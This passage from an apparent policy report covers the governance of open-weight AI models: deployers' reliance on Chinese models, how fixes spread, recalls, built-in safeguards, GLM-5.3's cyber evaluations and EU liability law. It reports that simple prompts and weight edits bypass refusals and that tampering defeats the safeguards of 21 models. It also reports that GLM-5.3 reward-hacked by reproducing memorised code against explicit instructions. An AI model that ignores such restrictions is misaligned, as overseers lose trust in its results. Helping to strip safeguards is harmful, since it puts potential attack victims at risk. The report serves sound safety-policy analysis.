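Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has not paid Alibaba for the models and has no commercial agreement with the company.

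This arrangement protects customers' data from Alibaba, but it also means Alibaba has no customer account through which to warn Airbnb about a flaw. Airbnb would have to notice a corrected version itself. To keep its customisation, it would then have to move its fine-tuning to the new weights and test whether the assistant still gave customers correct answers about refunds.

DoorDash would have to watch many more developers' pages. It told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It had spent at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each of 25 Chinese model families that it had approved and deployed. One of these models was part of a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash said it could replace most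 of the others almost immediately.

Six months is therefore the worst case the company reported, and it is an estimate for replacing the model with a different one. Installing a corrected version of the same model should normally be quicker, because it would accept the same inputs and behave in much the same way.

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out, Bot Mutiny reports. Until then, a bank that used Cursor could have read a warning about K2.5 and concluded that it wasn't affected. Anysphere would have known, and if it ran Composer 2 as a service, it could have repaired the model for all its customers at once. Hiding a model's origin is therefore less of a problem for repairs when the company hiding it is competent and willing to act, but a serious one when the company is careless,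 because its customers don't know to ask about the original model.

Cursor has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint. That may be easier for Cursor than for most companies, because SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought it in August.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. It argues that models are harder to trace than equipment because people can rename them and put them into other products, and the report's evidence supports this. The comparison is less convincing about the cost of removal, because replacing a model requires no physical work on towers, and DoorDash could change most of its models quickly.

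These three companies chose their models deliberately, employ many engineers and had to answer questions from Congress, so they probably know more about the models they use than a typical small company does. The report recommends a standard for recording where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

### An invented example of how a fix spreads

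A small calculation can show how these delays add up. The numbers in it are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real model. Divide the use of a flawed model into channels, and give each channel three numbers:

- s is the channel's share of all use.
- u is the part of the channel that will ever update.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the typical delay in weeks among those who do update.

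The share of all use that is still exposed to the flaw after t weeks is the sum over the channels of

s × [1 − u × (1 − e^(−t/τ))]

The term e^(−t/τ) starts at 1 and falls towards 0. After τ weeks, about 63% of those who will ever update have done so. Over a very long time, a channel's exposed share approaches s × (1 − u), the part that never updates.

Suppose hosted services account for 50% of all use, private copies for 30%, and derivatives for 20%. Suppose also that the fix reaches 90% of hosted services, typically after 2 weeks; 40% of private copies, typically after 12 weeks; and only 10% of derivatives, typically after 26 weeks. The table gives the exposed use in each channel as a percentage of all use.

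| Weeks after the fix | Hosted services | Private copies | Derivatives | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 26.6% | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| 12 | 5.1% | 22.4% | 19.3% | 46.8% |
| 26 | 5.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% | 43.1% |
| Eventually | 5.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 41.0% |

The share of use still exposed falls quickly in the first month, because the hosted services update. More than half of all use is still exposed at the end of that month, although someone who looked only at the large inference providers would think the fix had almost finished spreading. The share is about 47% after 12 weeks, then falls slowly towards 41% and stays there for good.

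With these numbers, persuading more people to update reduces exposure more than making the same people update faster. If everyone who updates did so in half the time, exposure after 12 weeks would be 43% instead of 47%, but it would still eventually fall to 41%. If 80% of private copies got the fix instead of 40%, exposure would be 39% after 12 weeks and would eventually fall to 29%.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because people also leave old models for better ones, and the calculation counts those who switch to another company's model only if u includes them. The calculation also treats all use as equally important, though a flaw in a hospital's private copy could do more harm than the same flaw in a thousand copies used to write birthday poems.

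### Why updates by others do not disarm an attacker

The calculation is useful for a flaw that harms the person running the model, because everyone who installs the fix is safer. It gives the wrong answer for a misuse flaw, such as a willingness to help with cyberattacks. Suppose that in the invented example, 1,000 criminals have private copies of the old version. None of them installs the fix, so their u is 0. After 12 weeks, total exposure has fallen to 47% because honest people have updated, but all 1,000 criminals can still misuse the model as before.

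If a criminal knows how to break into a hospital's booking system, the hospital can patch the system to stop the attack. But if a flaw in a model lets the criminal misuse it to attack the hospital, the patch would have to go on the criminal's computer. Updating the hospital's own models would not make it any safer from that attack.

The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. If the attacker was using DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could close the account or change the model, but it could not do either if the attacker was running a downloaded copy.

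Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The people who made these modified models do not want a version that refuses more requests, and anyone can download the models.

A stricter version can still reduce casual misuse, because inference providers can install it and people who look for the model later may download the newest version. But a criminal group that already has a working copy is unaffected until it wants a newer model.

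### What happened when developers withdrew models

A developer can also take the old version down. Several have done so, but each time other people kept the model available.

In April 2024, a research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and removed it about a day later. The team said it had forgotten to run a toxicity test that the company required before release. By then people had downloaded the weights, and they soon put copies back on Hugging Face. The licence allowed anyone to share the models, so Microsoft had little legal basis for stopping this. Inference providers sold access to the largest model for months afterwards.

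In August 2024, the American company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been public for almost two years, without explanation. Researchers at Stanford had reported in December 2023 that the data used to train such models included images of child sexual abuse, and had called for people to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked protections. The deletion caused errors in programs that loaded the model from Runway's page. Other users then put up a copy, and people could fix their programs by changing one line.

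Microsoft withdrew another model, VibeVoice, in September 2025, only weeks after publishing it. VibeVoice turns text into long recordings of realistic speech, and Microsoft said people had used it in ways that didn't match its stated purpose. The company disabled the project's code page and stopped offering the largest version of the model, but users had already copied both and continued to share them. People could still use these copies to fake conversations.

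These cases show that withdrawn models can remain available, but not how many people stopped using them. Some users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 may have switched to a newer model when their program stopped working, instead of looking for the mirror.

Withdrawing a model can also make repairs harder, because the developer's page is the obvious place to post a warning or a corrected version. If the developer deletes the page and offers no replacement, honest users may download the old weights from a mirror that has no warning. Removing the faulty files but keeping a page that explains the problem would usually be better.

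### What a recall under the AI Act could achieve

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may first hold talks with the provider and make any promises the provider offers in them legally binding.

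The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means stopping its supply, and recalling it means getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it. These measures suit a faulty machine, which the manufacturer can take back or switch off. A company that sent a file of weights back to Moonshot would still have the weights unless it also deleted its own copy, and Moonshot couldn't check whether it had done so.

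An order could still do some good. If Moonshot obeyed, it would stop offering the old version on its own pages and change the model behind its service. Hugging Face and European cloud companies would have a strong reason to remove their copies, though the order was not addressed to them. European banks and hospitals would learn about the problem from the news, and their lawyers would probably tell them to stop using the model. If the flaw harms users, many of those who want it fixed could therefore hear about it sooner than from a notice on Hugging Face.

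In the invented example, suppose an order made every hosted service in the world drop the flawed version. Eventual exposure would fall from 41% of use to 36%, because 5% of use was on hosted services that never updated. The remaining 36% would be in private copies and derivatives, and reducing it much further would require persuading people whom the order didn't bind.

Article 93 would not bind the makers of most derivatives, because it applies to providers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. National authorities can separately order companies to withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, including a chatbot built on the model. But they would have to find out which model the chatbot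 used, and Composer 2 shows that a company's customers may not know.

A recall would also do very little to prevent misuse. The Commission's powers cover only the European market, so a criminal elsewhere could still use the old version to attack a hospital in Lyon.

The Commission could also easily take months to order a recall, because it would normally have to request information, evaluate the model and perhaps hold talks first. WizardLM-2 was officially available for only about a day before its developer voluntarily withdrew it, but other people copied it in that time and kept it in circulation.

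## Safeguards built in before release

The developer of an open-weight model can add safeguards to the weights until it uploads them. After that, other people can modify the weights, so the safeguards have to keep working despite those changes.

Most published models rely on trained refusal. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In post-training, a shorter stage, the developer teaches it to answer questions, write working code and turn down harmful requests. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may therefore still contain the method, and anyone who removes the refusal can retrieve it.

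Researchers have tried three ways to protect the weights better than this. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, or use unlearning to try to remove knowledge the model already has. Casper and colleagues warn that enough further training on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering slow and expensive. A safeguard that costs a few thousand dollars to remove may deter a teenager but not a ransomware gang.

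### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models with little knowledge of biological weapons. Their filter searched the training documents for suspicious terms and passed many of the matches to a small AI classifier, which determined whether they were kept. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with the filter and some without, so that the models differed mainly in their training data.

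The researchers then attacked the models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 long books. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack and did no worse than the others on unrelated subjects. UK AISI, which took part in the research, says filtering is more than ten times as effective against this kind of attack as defences that developers add after training.

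Filtering probably lasts longer because the model never learned the missing material, so an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model, which takes expertise as well as computing time. The filter used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the models, although it also removed many harmless documents.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody put in the prompt. If a person already has the right scientific papers, or connects the model to a search engine that finds them, the model may be able to explain and apply them. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know what to look for.

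OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. It had filtered dangerous biological material from the training data, but its own researchers found the filter ineffective, Casper and colleagues report. In tests before release, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). The best models in the comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add to the biological abilities of open models, but the addition looked small because DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models already scored about as well.

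It is hard to say why one filter worked and the other didn't. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it. The models in O'Brien's study were also far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, though nobody has established this. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

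### Which dangers a filter can remove

Text explaining pathogen methods is well suited to filtering because it is a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's training data. A model trained without it can still write contracts or fix a website. Vaccine researchers might miss some of the filtered material, but most customers wouldn't notice its absence.

A filter can also be too narrow. Casper and colleagues find that removing the data for an entire field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, while removing a niche topic does not. One likely reason is that a model trained on the rest of virology can learn one missing method from only a few documents.

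Filtering training data is a poor way to make a model keep refusing harmful requests. A developer can remove toxic text, or examples of someone complying with a harmful request, but the protection doesn't last. A model can learn to comply from very few examples because agreeing to answer a question about toxins requires no knowledge, unlike making a toxin, which requires a lot.

It is still unclear whether filtering can limit a model's hacking skill. Finding a mistake in how a program handles memory takes much the same work whether the programmer wants to repair it or exploit it. A filter could remove collections of ready-made attacks, but if it also removed discussions of memory errors and network protocols, the model would become worse at the programming that customers pay for.

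Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which the company announced on 14 August 2026, illustrates the difficulty. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai says the model's cyber abilities grew faster than it had expected. The gains came from new post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If so, there was no new pretraining data to filter. To prevent the gains, Z.ai would have had to change the post-training or build a new base model with less knowledge of cybersecurity, which would probably have been worse at programming.

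### Resisting tampering and removing knowledge

Tamper-resistant training simulates an attacker's attempt to retrain the model for harmful behaviour. The developer trains a temporary copy of the model towards that behaviour, measures how far it gets, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. The developer repeats this many times, and keeps training the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful.

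These defences can fail when real attackers do something the developer didn't rehearse. In 2024 Qi and colleagues retested two published defences of this kind and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. UK AISI's researchers say that people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

Unlearning has a similar problem. The developer trains the model to do badly on text about a dangerous subject, while training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. The model then fails tests on the dangerous subject, but it may still contain the knowledge without outputting it.

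Deeb and Roger ran an experiment in 2024 to tell these two possibilities apart. They retrained models that had been through unlearning on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that weren't included in the retraining. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. They couldn't have learned those answers from the retraining, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

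The broadest test of built-in safeguards so far is TamperBench, a free tool that runs a standard set of attacks on a model. A team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the research non-profit FAR.AI used it on 21 popular open-weight language models and managed to tamper with all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Saad Hossain, who led the study, concluded that today's defences can't guarantee that a published model will stay safe when someone wants to change it.

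The safeguards failed in all 21 models, but not necessarily with equal ease. Sirisha Rambhatla, another of the researchers, also said the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, although a closed developer that lets customers fine-tune its models can at least inspect the customers' training examples.

### Offering the model as a service first

A developer can also release a model in stages. It might begin with a few trusted testers, then sell access through its own servers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Until it publishes them, it has the same controls as a closed developer and can still decide to withhold them, as Moonshot could during the eleven days before it published Kimi K3's weights.

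Staged release, which starts with a hosted service, can catch mistakes that would otherwise become permanent. But customers of a hosted service can't alter the weights, so the developer may learn how people try to trick the model with prompts without learning what they could do after a week of retraining it. UK AISI therefore recommends audits in which outsiders get the weights before release and train the model to be as dangerous as possible. It considers these audits and data filtering two of the most important measures for open-weight models.

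Even a good audit can miss something. According to Zhang, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, the score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4.

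Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Security firms that Z.ai had vetted took part in the tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these limits temporary guardrails and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the companies' strongest cyber models. Z.ai's limits could last only until 28 August, when it put the weights on Hugging Face and anyone it had turned away could download the model.

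The licence does little to replace this control. Some reports described it as the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page on Hugging Face, lists a custom one. It lets people run the model, fine-tune it and make derivatives, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. But a business that sells access to the model or lets others fine-tune it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if the business and its affiliates have had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

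This condition could affect Microsoft or Google, which already have large security teams. It doesn't apply to a small inference provider, which is more likely to have careless customers, or to a criminal with a rented server. Like Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, it mainly gives the developer some leverage over big cloud companies.

### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Three other organisations have tested the model's cyber abilities in some detail.

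| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | ExploitBench: complete attacks in 410 attempts | 50 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Anthropic, September | Taking control of a program, in 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4 | Mythos Preview: 6; GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: 0 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | ExploitBench: average score out of 16 on 41 tasks | 8.34 | GLM-5.2: 3.37; Claude Opus 4.8: 5.22 |
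| Irregular, October | Attacks with several stages on simulated networks | 3 of 13 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a separate, slightly different test |

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months before its report and restricted access because of the model's hacking ability. The difference between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be due to chance, so on this test a model that anyone can download did about as well as one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely.

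*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) also describes sessions in which Anthropic's researchers worked alongside the model. In one, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two known flaws into a working attack. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

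Anthropic also tested the safeguards. Its *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The 100% figure is for a copy of the model whose refusals Anthropic had weakened by changing the weights. Prompts alone succeeded against the unmodified model in 64% or 92% of trials, depending on the type of prompt, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*.

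Making the altered copy took about 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, worth about $4,400. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of harmful requests on three standard tests. It did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few per cent on some measures of cyber ability. For a criminal group, $4,400 is a modest cost, and only one person has to pay it if that person then shares the file.

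The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. But that comparison favours closed models almost by definition, since Anthropic's customers can't change Claude's weights. GLM-5.3 would have done better in Anthropic's tests if Z.ai had kept the model on its own servers behind filters.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so Anthropic's results need independent confirmation. Two government bodies, CAISI and the Japanese institute, support its account of the model's abilities. Nobody has independently confirmed the $4,400 figure, although the TamperBench results make it plausible that someone could remove the refusals at moderate cost.

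In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The testers found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything to the scoring tool. They changed three settings, mostly for how the test handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. The institute warns that a low score doesn't prove that an open-weight model lacks an ability, because attackers can adjust settings too.

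It also warns against reading too much into the high score. The test ran V8, the browser component under attack, without the other protections of a real browser. The flaws were publicly known, so the model may have trained on descriptions of them or even on finished attacks.

Irregular, a security company, planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and then examined successful runs for this kind of memorisation. In about 80% of the runs it examined, code the model had reproduced from memory contributed to the answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that can reproduce the original program may spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a mistake that has been in a program from the start.

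This broke no rules in that test, but in separate tests Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by ignoring a restriction that the task depended on. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. The finding about GLM-5.3 makes it look somewhat less skilled at finding flaws and less trustworthy for the companies that use it. It does little to reduce the risk to potential victims, since an attack recalled from memory can still work.

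Memorisation also doesn't explain the three network attacks that GLM-5.3 completed. To complete them, it had to break into one program, use it to reach internal services, coordinate several machines and extract the target data. Irregular tested the weights as Z.ai had published them. The model refused none of the 13 scenarios, so Irregular had no refusals to remove.

None of these tests compared the model before and after Z.ai's two weeks of extra work, so they can't show whether the delay made it safer. Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings. The accounts of the four assessments don't mention a revised version of the weights.

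### The developer's choice

No foreign government required Z.ai's two-week wait, and none could have extended it to four weeks. The company was already on the US Entity List, so the US government had little left to threaten it with. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies recognise withholding a dangerous model's weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

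Filtering training data is even harder for a foreign government to require, because the developer has to do it before pretraining, perhaps a year before foreign officials can examine the model. Most developers don't publish their training data, so an outsider would struggle to check a promise to filter it. The developer also loses out if filtering makes its model weaker or later than a competitor's, while many of the people filtering protects live in other countries.

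A government can make the safer choice cheaper for developers by funding research and publishing the results. UK AISI did this when it helped to test data filtering. Engineers at Z.ai can read about the method, but the British government cannot make them use it.

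## Duties on companies that deploy released models

The British government can require a British insurer to keep a list of the models it runs and replace any that turn out to be faulty, even though it can't make the Chinese developer Z.ai filter its training data. The insurer is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations. Unlike a ban, these duties let the insurer keep using a foreign model as long as it keeps track of the model and deals with any faults.

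### From an inventory to proof of repair

If researchers found that Kimi K2.5 writes insecure code, a regulator might want every company in the country to deal with the problem within a month. Each company would need to already have an up-to-date inventory of its AI models, listing each model's exact version, the products that use it and the person responsible for it.

Somebody would have to tell companies about flaws in the models they deploy. The CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities rarely includes flaws in model weights, so a testing body such as CAISI or UK AISI would probably have to publish its own notices. A notice could include the hash of each faulty file, so that companies could search their inventories for it automatically.

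The deadline has a precedent in a 2021 order from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The order required civilian agencies to fix every flaw on CISA's list of software flaws that attackers were already using, normally within two weeks if the flaw was recent. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and a flaw in weights may have neither. A rule for models would therefore have to accept other responses, such as adding a filter, taking the model off risky tasks or switching it off. Otherwise a company could break the law just because Moonshot had never published a fix. Regulators would also need to allow extensions, because one of DoorDash's models could take six months to replace.

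The company could prove that it had acted by showing the hash of the file its servers now load, the date of the change and the results of a test for the flaw. The test matters most because a flaw can survive in a quantised copy of the corrected model. Regulators couldn't visit every company, but they could inspect a sample and fine those that had falsified their records.

In the earlier invented example of how a fix spreads, 41% of use stayed exposed permanently, largely because most private copies and derivatives never got the fix. If a legal duty raised the share of private copies that updated from 40% to 80%, and the share of derivatives from 10% to 60%, the exposed share of use would eventually fall to 19%. Nobody knows whether a real law would have such a large effect.

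### What an AI bill of materials would record

Software companies already use bills of materials, which list the components in a program. An AI bill of materials would also list the models. Garberding (2026) names training data, weights, fine-tuning and prompts as the components that an AI system adds. It also names two formats that can describe them, CycloneDX ML-BOM and SPDX 3.0.

A hash can be used to find exact copies of a faulty model, but fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. A bank could not tell from the hash of Cursor's Composer 2 that Anysphere built it on Kimi K2.5. The record would also have to list the earlier models each model was built on, so that renamed derivatives could be identified.

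| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights in use | Finding exact copies of a faulty file |
| Name, version and hash of the parent model and every earlier ancestor | Finding derivatives that have new names |
| Changes made, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantisation | Judging whether the flaw is likely to have survived |
| Other models whose answers served as training data | Finding flaws passed on by distillation |
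| Fine-tuning examples and where the company keeps them | Repeating the fine-tuning on corrected weights |
| System prompt, prompt template and loading software | Finding flaws outside the weights |
| Products and tasks that use the model | Deciding what to test or switch off |

A country-of-origin label isn't enough. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the network company Cisco which found that such labels can hide the models a product depends on and the behaviour it inherits from them. For example, an American company could truthfully describe Composer 2 as its own product, but a customer would still need to know that it depends on Kimi.

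The record's accuracy also depends on earlier developers honestly naming the models they built on. If someone posts a derivative on Hugging Face without naming the original, a company that downloads it may fill in every entry in good faith and still record the model's origins incorrectly.

### Testing a model's ancestry

Researchers can check a claim about a model's origin by comparing its weights with those of other models. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, and traces of that starting point survive a lot of further training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, even when one model had been fine-tuned at length. Someone can hide a model's origin from the simpler tests by rearranging its weights, which does not change its answers,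 so the team also designed a test that withstands this.

Customers often can't see a model's weights, but they can still compare its answers with those of a suspected parent model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) did this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They gave both models the same prompts and measured how often the two continued the text in the same way. The test counted the models as related if they agreed much more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, it found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model tested had only four billion parameters, so the results may not hold for one as large as Kimi K2.5.

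False alarms would be a bigger problem if most of the products tested did not contain a derivative of the faulty model. Suppose a test catches 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. If 100 out of 1,000 products contain a derivative, the test would flag 85 of them and 45 of the other 900. A regulator could reasonably use such a result to ask a company questions, but not to fine it. A government that can order a domestic company to hand over its weights can use the more reliable kind of test, which requires them.

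Comparing weights also doesn't detect distillation. A test of the weights would correctly identify the smaller model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 as a relative of Llama, but wouldn't show where the model's bias came from.

### What the House chairmen recommended

In their November 2026 report, House committee chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar recommend a standard for identifying where models come from and an AI bill of materials that would let companies and agencies find out which models their systems contain. The same information would be just as useful for finding a flawed American model.

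Other recommendations would remove Chinese models even if no one had found a flaw in them. According to Yeni Şafak, the chairmen want to keep these models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. They also want CISA to coordinate reports of AI-related cyber incidents and an independent board to investigate the serious ones.

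Congress had not enacted any of the two chairmen's recommendations by 21 November, the day after the report came out. The recommendations had no legal force on their own, so an American company with no government contracts had no new duty to record its models.

Uren finds the report's security argument vague. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but he points out that this is probably true of any AI system. If he is right, the warning supports keeping track of every model more than it supports removing only the Chinese ones. Two think-tank analysts, Kyle Chan and Daniel Remler, thought purchasing rules and published security findings would be more workable than a ban, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

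### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union already has a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, that requires companies to maintain the software they sell. It covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The Act applies wherever the manufacturer is based, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act is rewriting the rules of digital products safety* (2025).

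Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within two weeks of a fix becoming available. The other duties, including security updates, start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act changed neither date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

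It is unclear whether the Act covers a file of weights by itself. The Act defines software as computer code. The European Commission's March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains computer code as instructions for a computer, in a programming language or in the binary form a processor runs. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they don't fit this description well. A court might still treat them as part of the software, since an AI program can't work without them. The Commission has said it may issue guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act, which could settle the matter.

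The law is clearer once somebody builds the weights into a product. Suppose a company in Lyon sells accountants a desktop program that contains a fine-tuned copy of Alibaba's Qwen. The company is the manufacturer because it sells the program under its own name, as the law firm CMS explains in *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*. The same would be true if the program used a closed model through an API. CMS adds that fine-tuning is a strong sign of "substantial modification", which makes whoever modifies the product the manufacturer of the modified version.

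Many uses of AI fall outside the Act. It doesn't cover a chatbot that people simply open in a web browser, though it can cover a server that an installed app needs in order to work. Nor does it cover software that a company makes for its own use and never supplies to anyone else, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*

### Free models and five years of support

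The Act exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Software counts as open source only if its source code is public and its licence lets everyone use, change and share it. Kimi K3 probably fails this test because its licence restricts large hosts. It is also unclear what counts as a model's source code. If it includes the training data and training code, most open-weight models don't qualify, even with an unrestricted licence.

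A developer can also lose the exemption without charging for the download. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free software can count as commercial if its supplier uses it to make money from other products or services. The Act might therefore cover a Chinese company that publishes weights partly to attract customers to its API, if weights count as software. European officials would still have trouble enforcing the Act against the company in China.

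None of this exempts the Lyon company, because it sells its program. It must check the components it uses and make the whole program comply with the Act, though it doesn't have to make Qwen itself comply. Even a basic check of the files can be worthwhile, because CMS reports that researchers found about 100 models on a large hosting site containing malicious code that ran when somebody loaded them. If the company finds a security flaw in Qwen, it must also tell Alibaba, though Alibaba may not reply.

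From December 2027, the Lyon company will have to deal with security flaws in new products for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Moonshot followed Kimi K2.5 with K3 within months, so a product could need fixes for years after the developer has moved to newer models. The manufacturer would then have to retrain the model, put a filter around it or switch to another one. A small fix doesn't normally require a new assessment of the product, but a new model might if it changes the security risks.

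Under the reporting duty, a company that sells a product built on R1 has nothing to report until an attacker exploits a flaw, even if CrowdStrike publishes a test showing that R1 writes insecure code for Tibetan customers. The Act covers weaknesses that attackers can use, so it may not address a model that gives wrong medical advice to everyone.

The Act requires manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials, but it has to cover only the top-level components, and they don't have to publish it. It might therefore name a bought-in coding assistant but omit the Kimi model inside it. CMS expects manufacturers will in practice need a separate bill of materials for AI. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's main rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

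### The new Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act lets officials punish a careless manufacturer, while the new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

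The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it excludes information. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act notes that source code alone counts as information under the directive. A file of weights might too, but no court has yet had to decide this, and one could find that weights are closer to a working program.

A European company that builds a product on a foreign model is again the manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model for free isn't liable. But a company that puts the volunteer's model in a commercial product is liable if the model makes the product defective. The victim could also sue a foreign developer that supplied the model commercially, but might struggle to collect damages.

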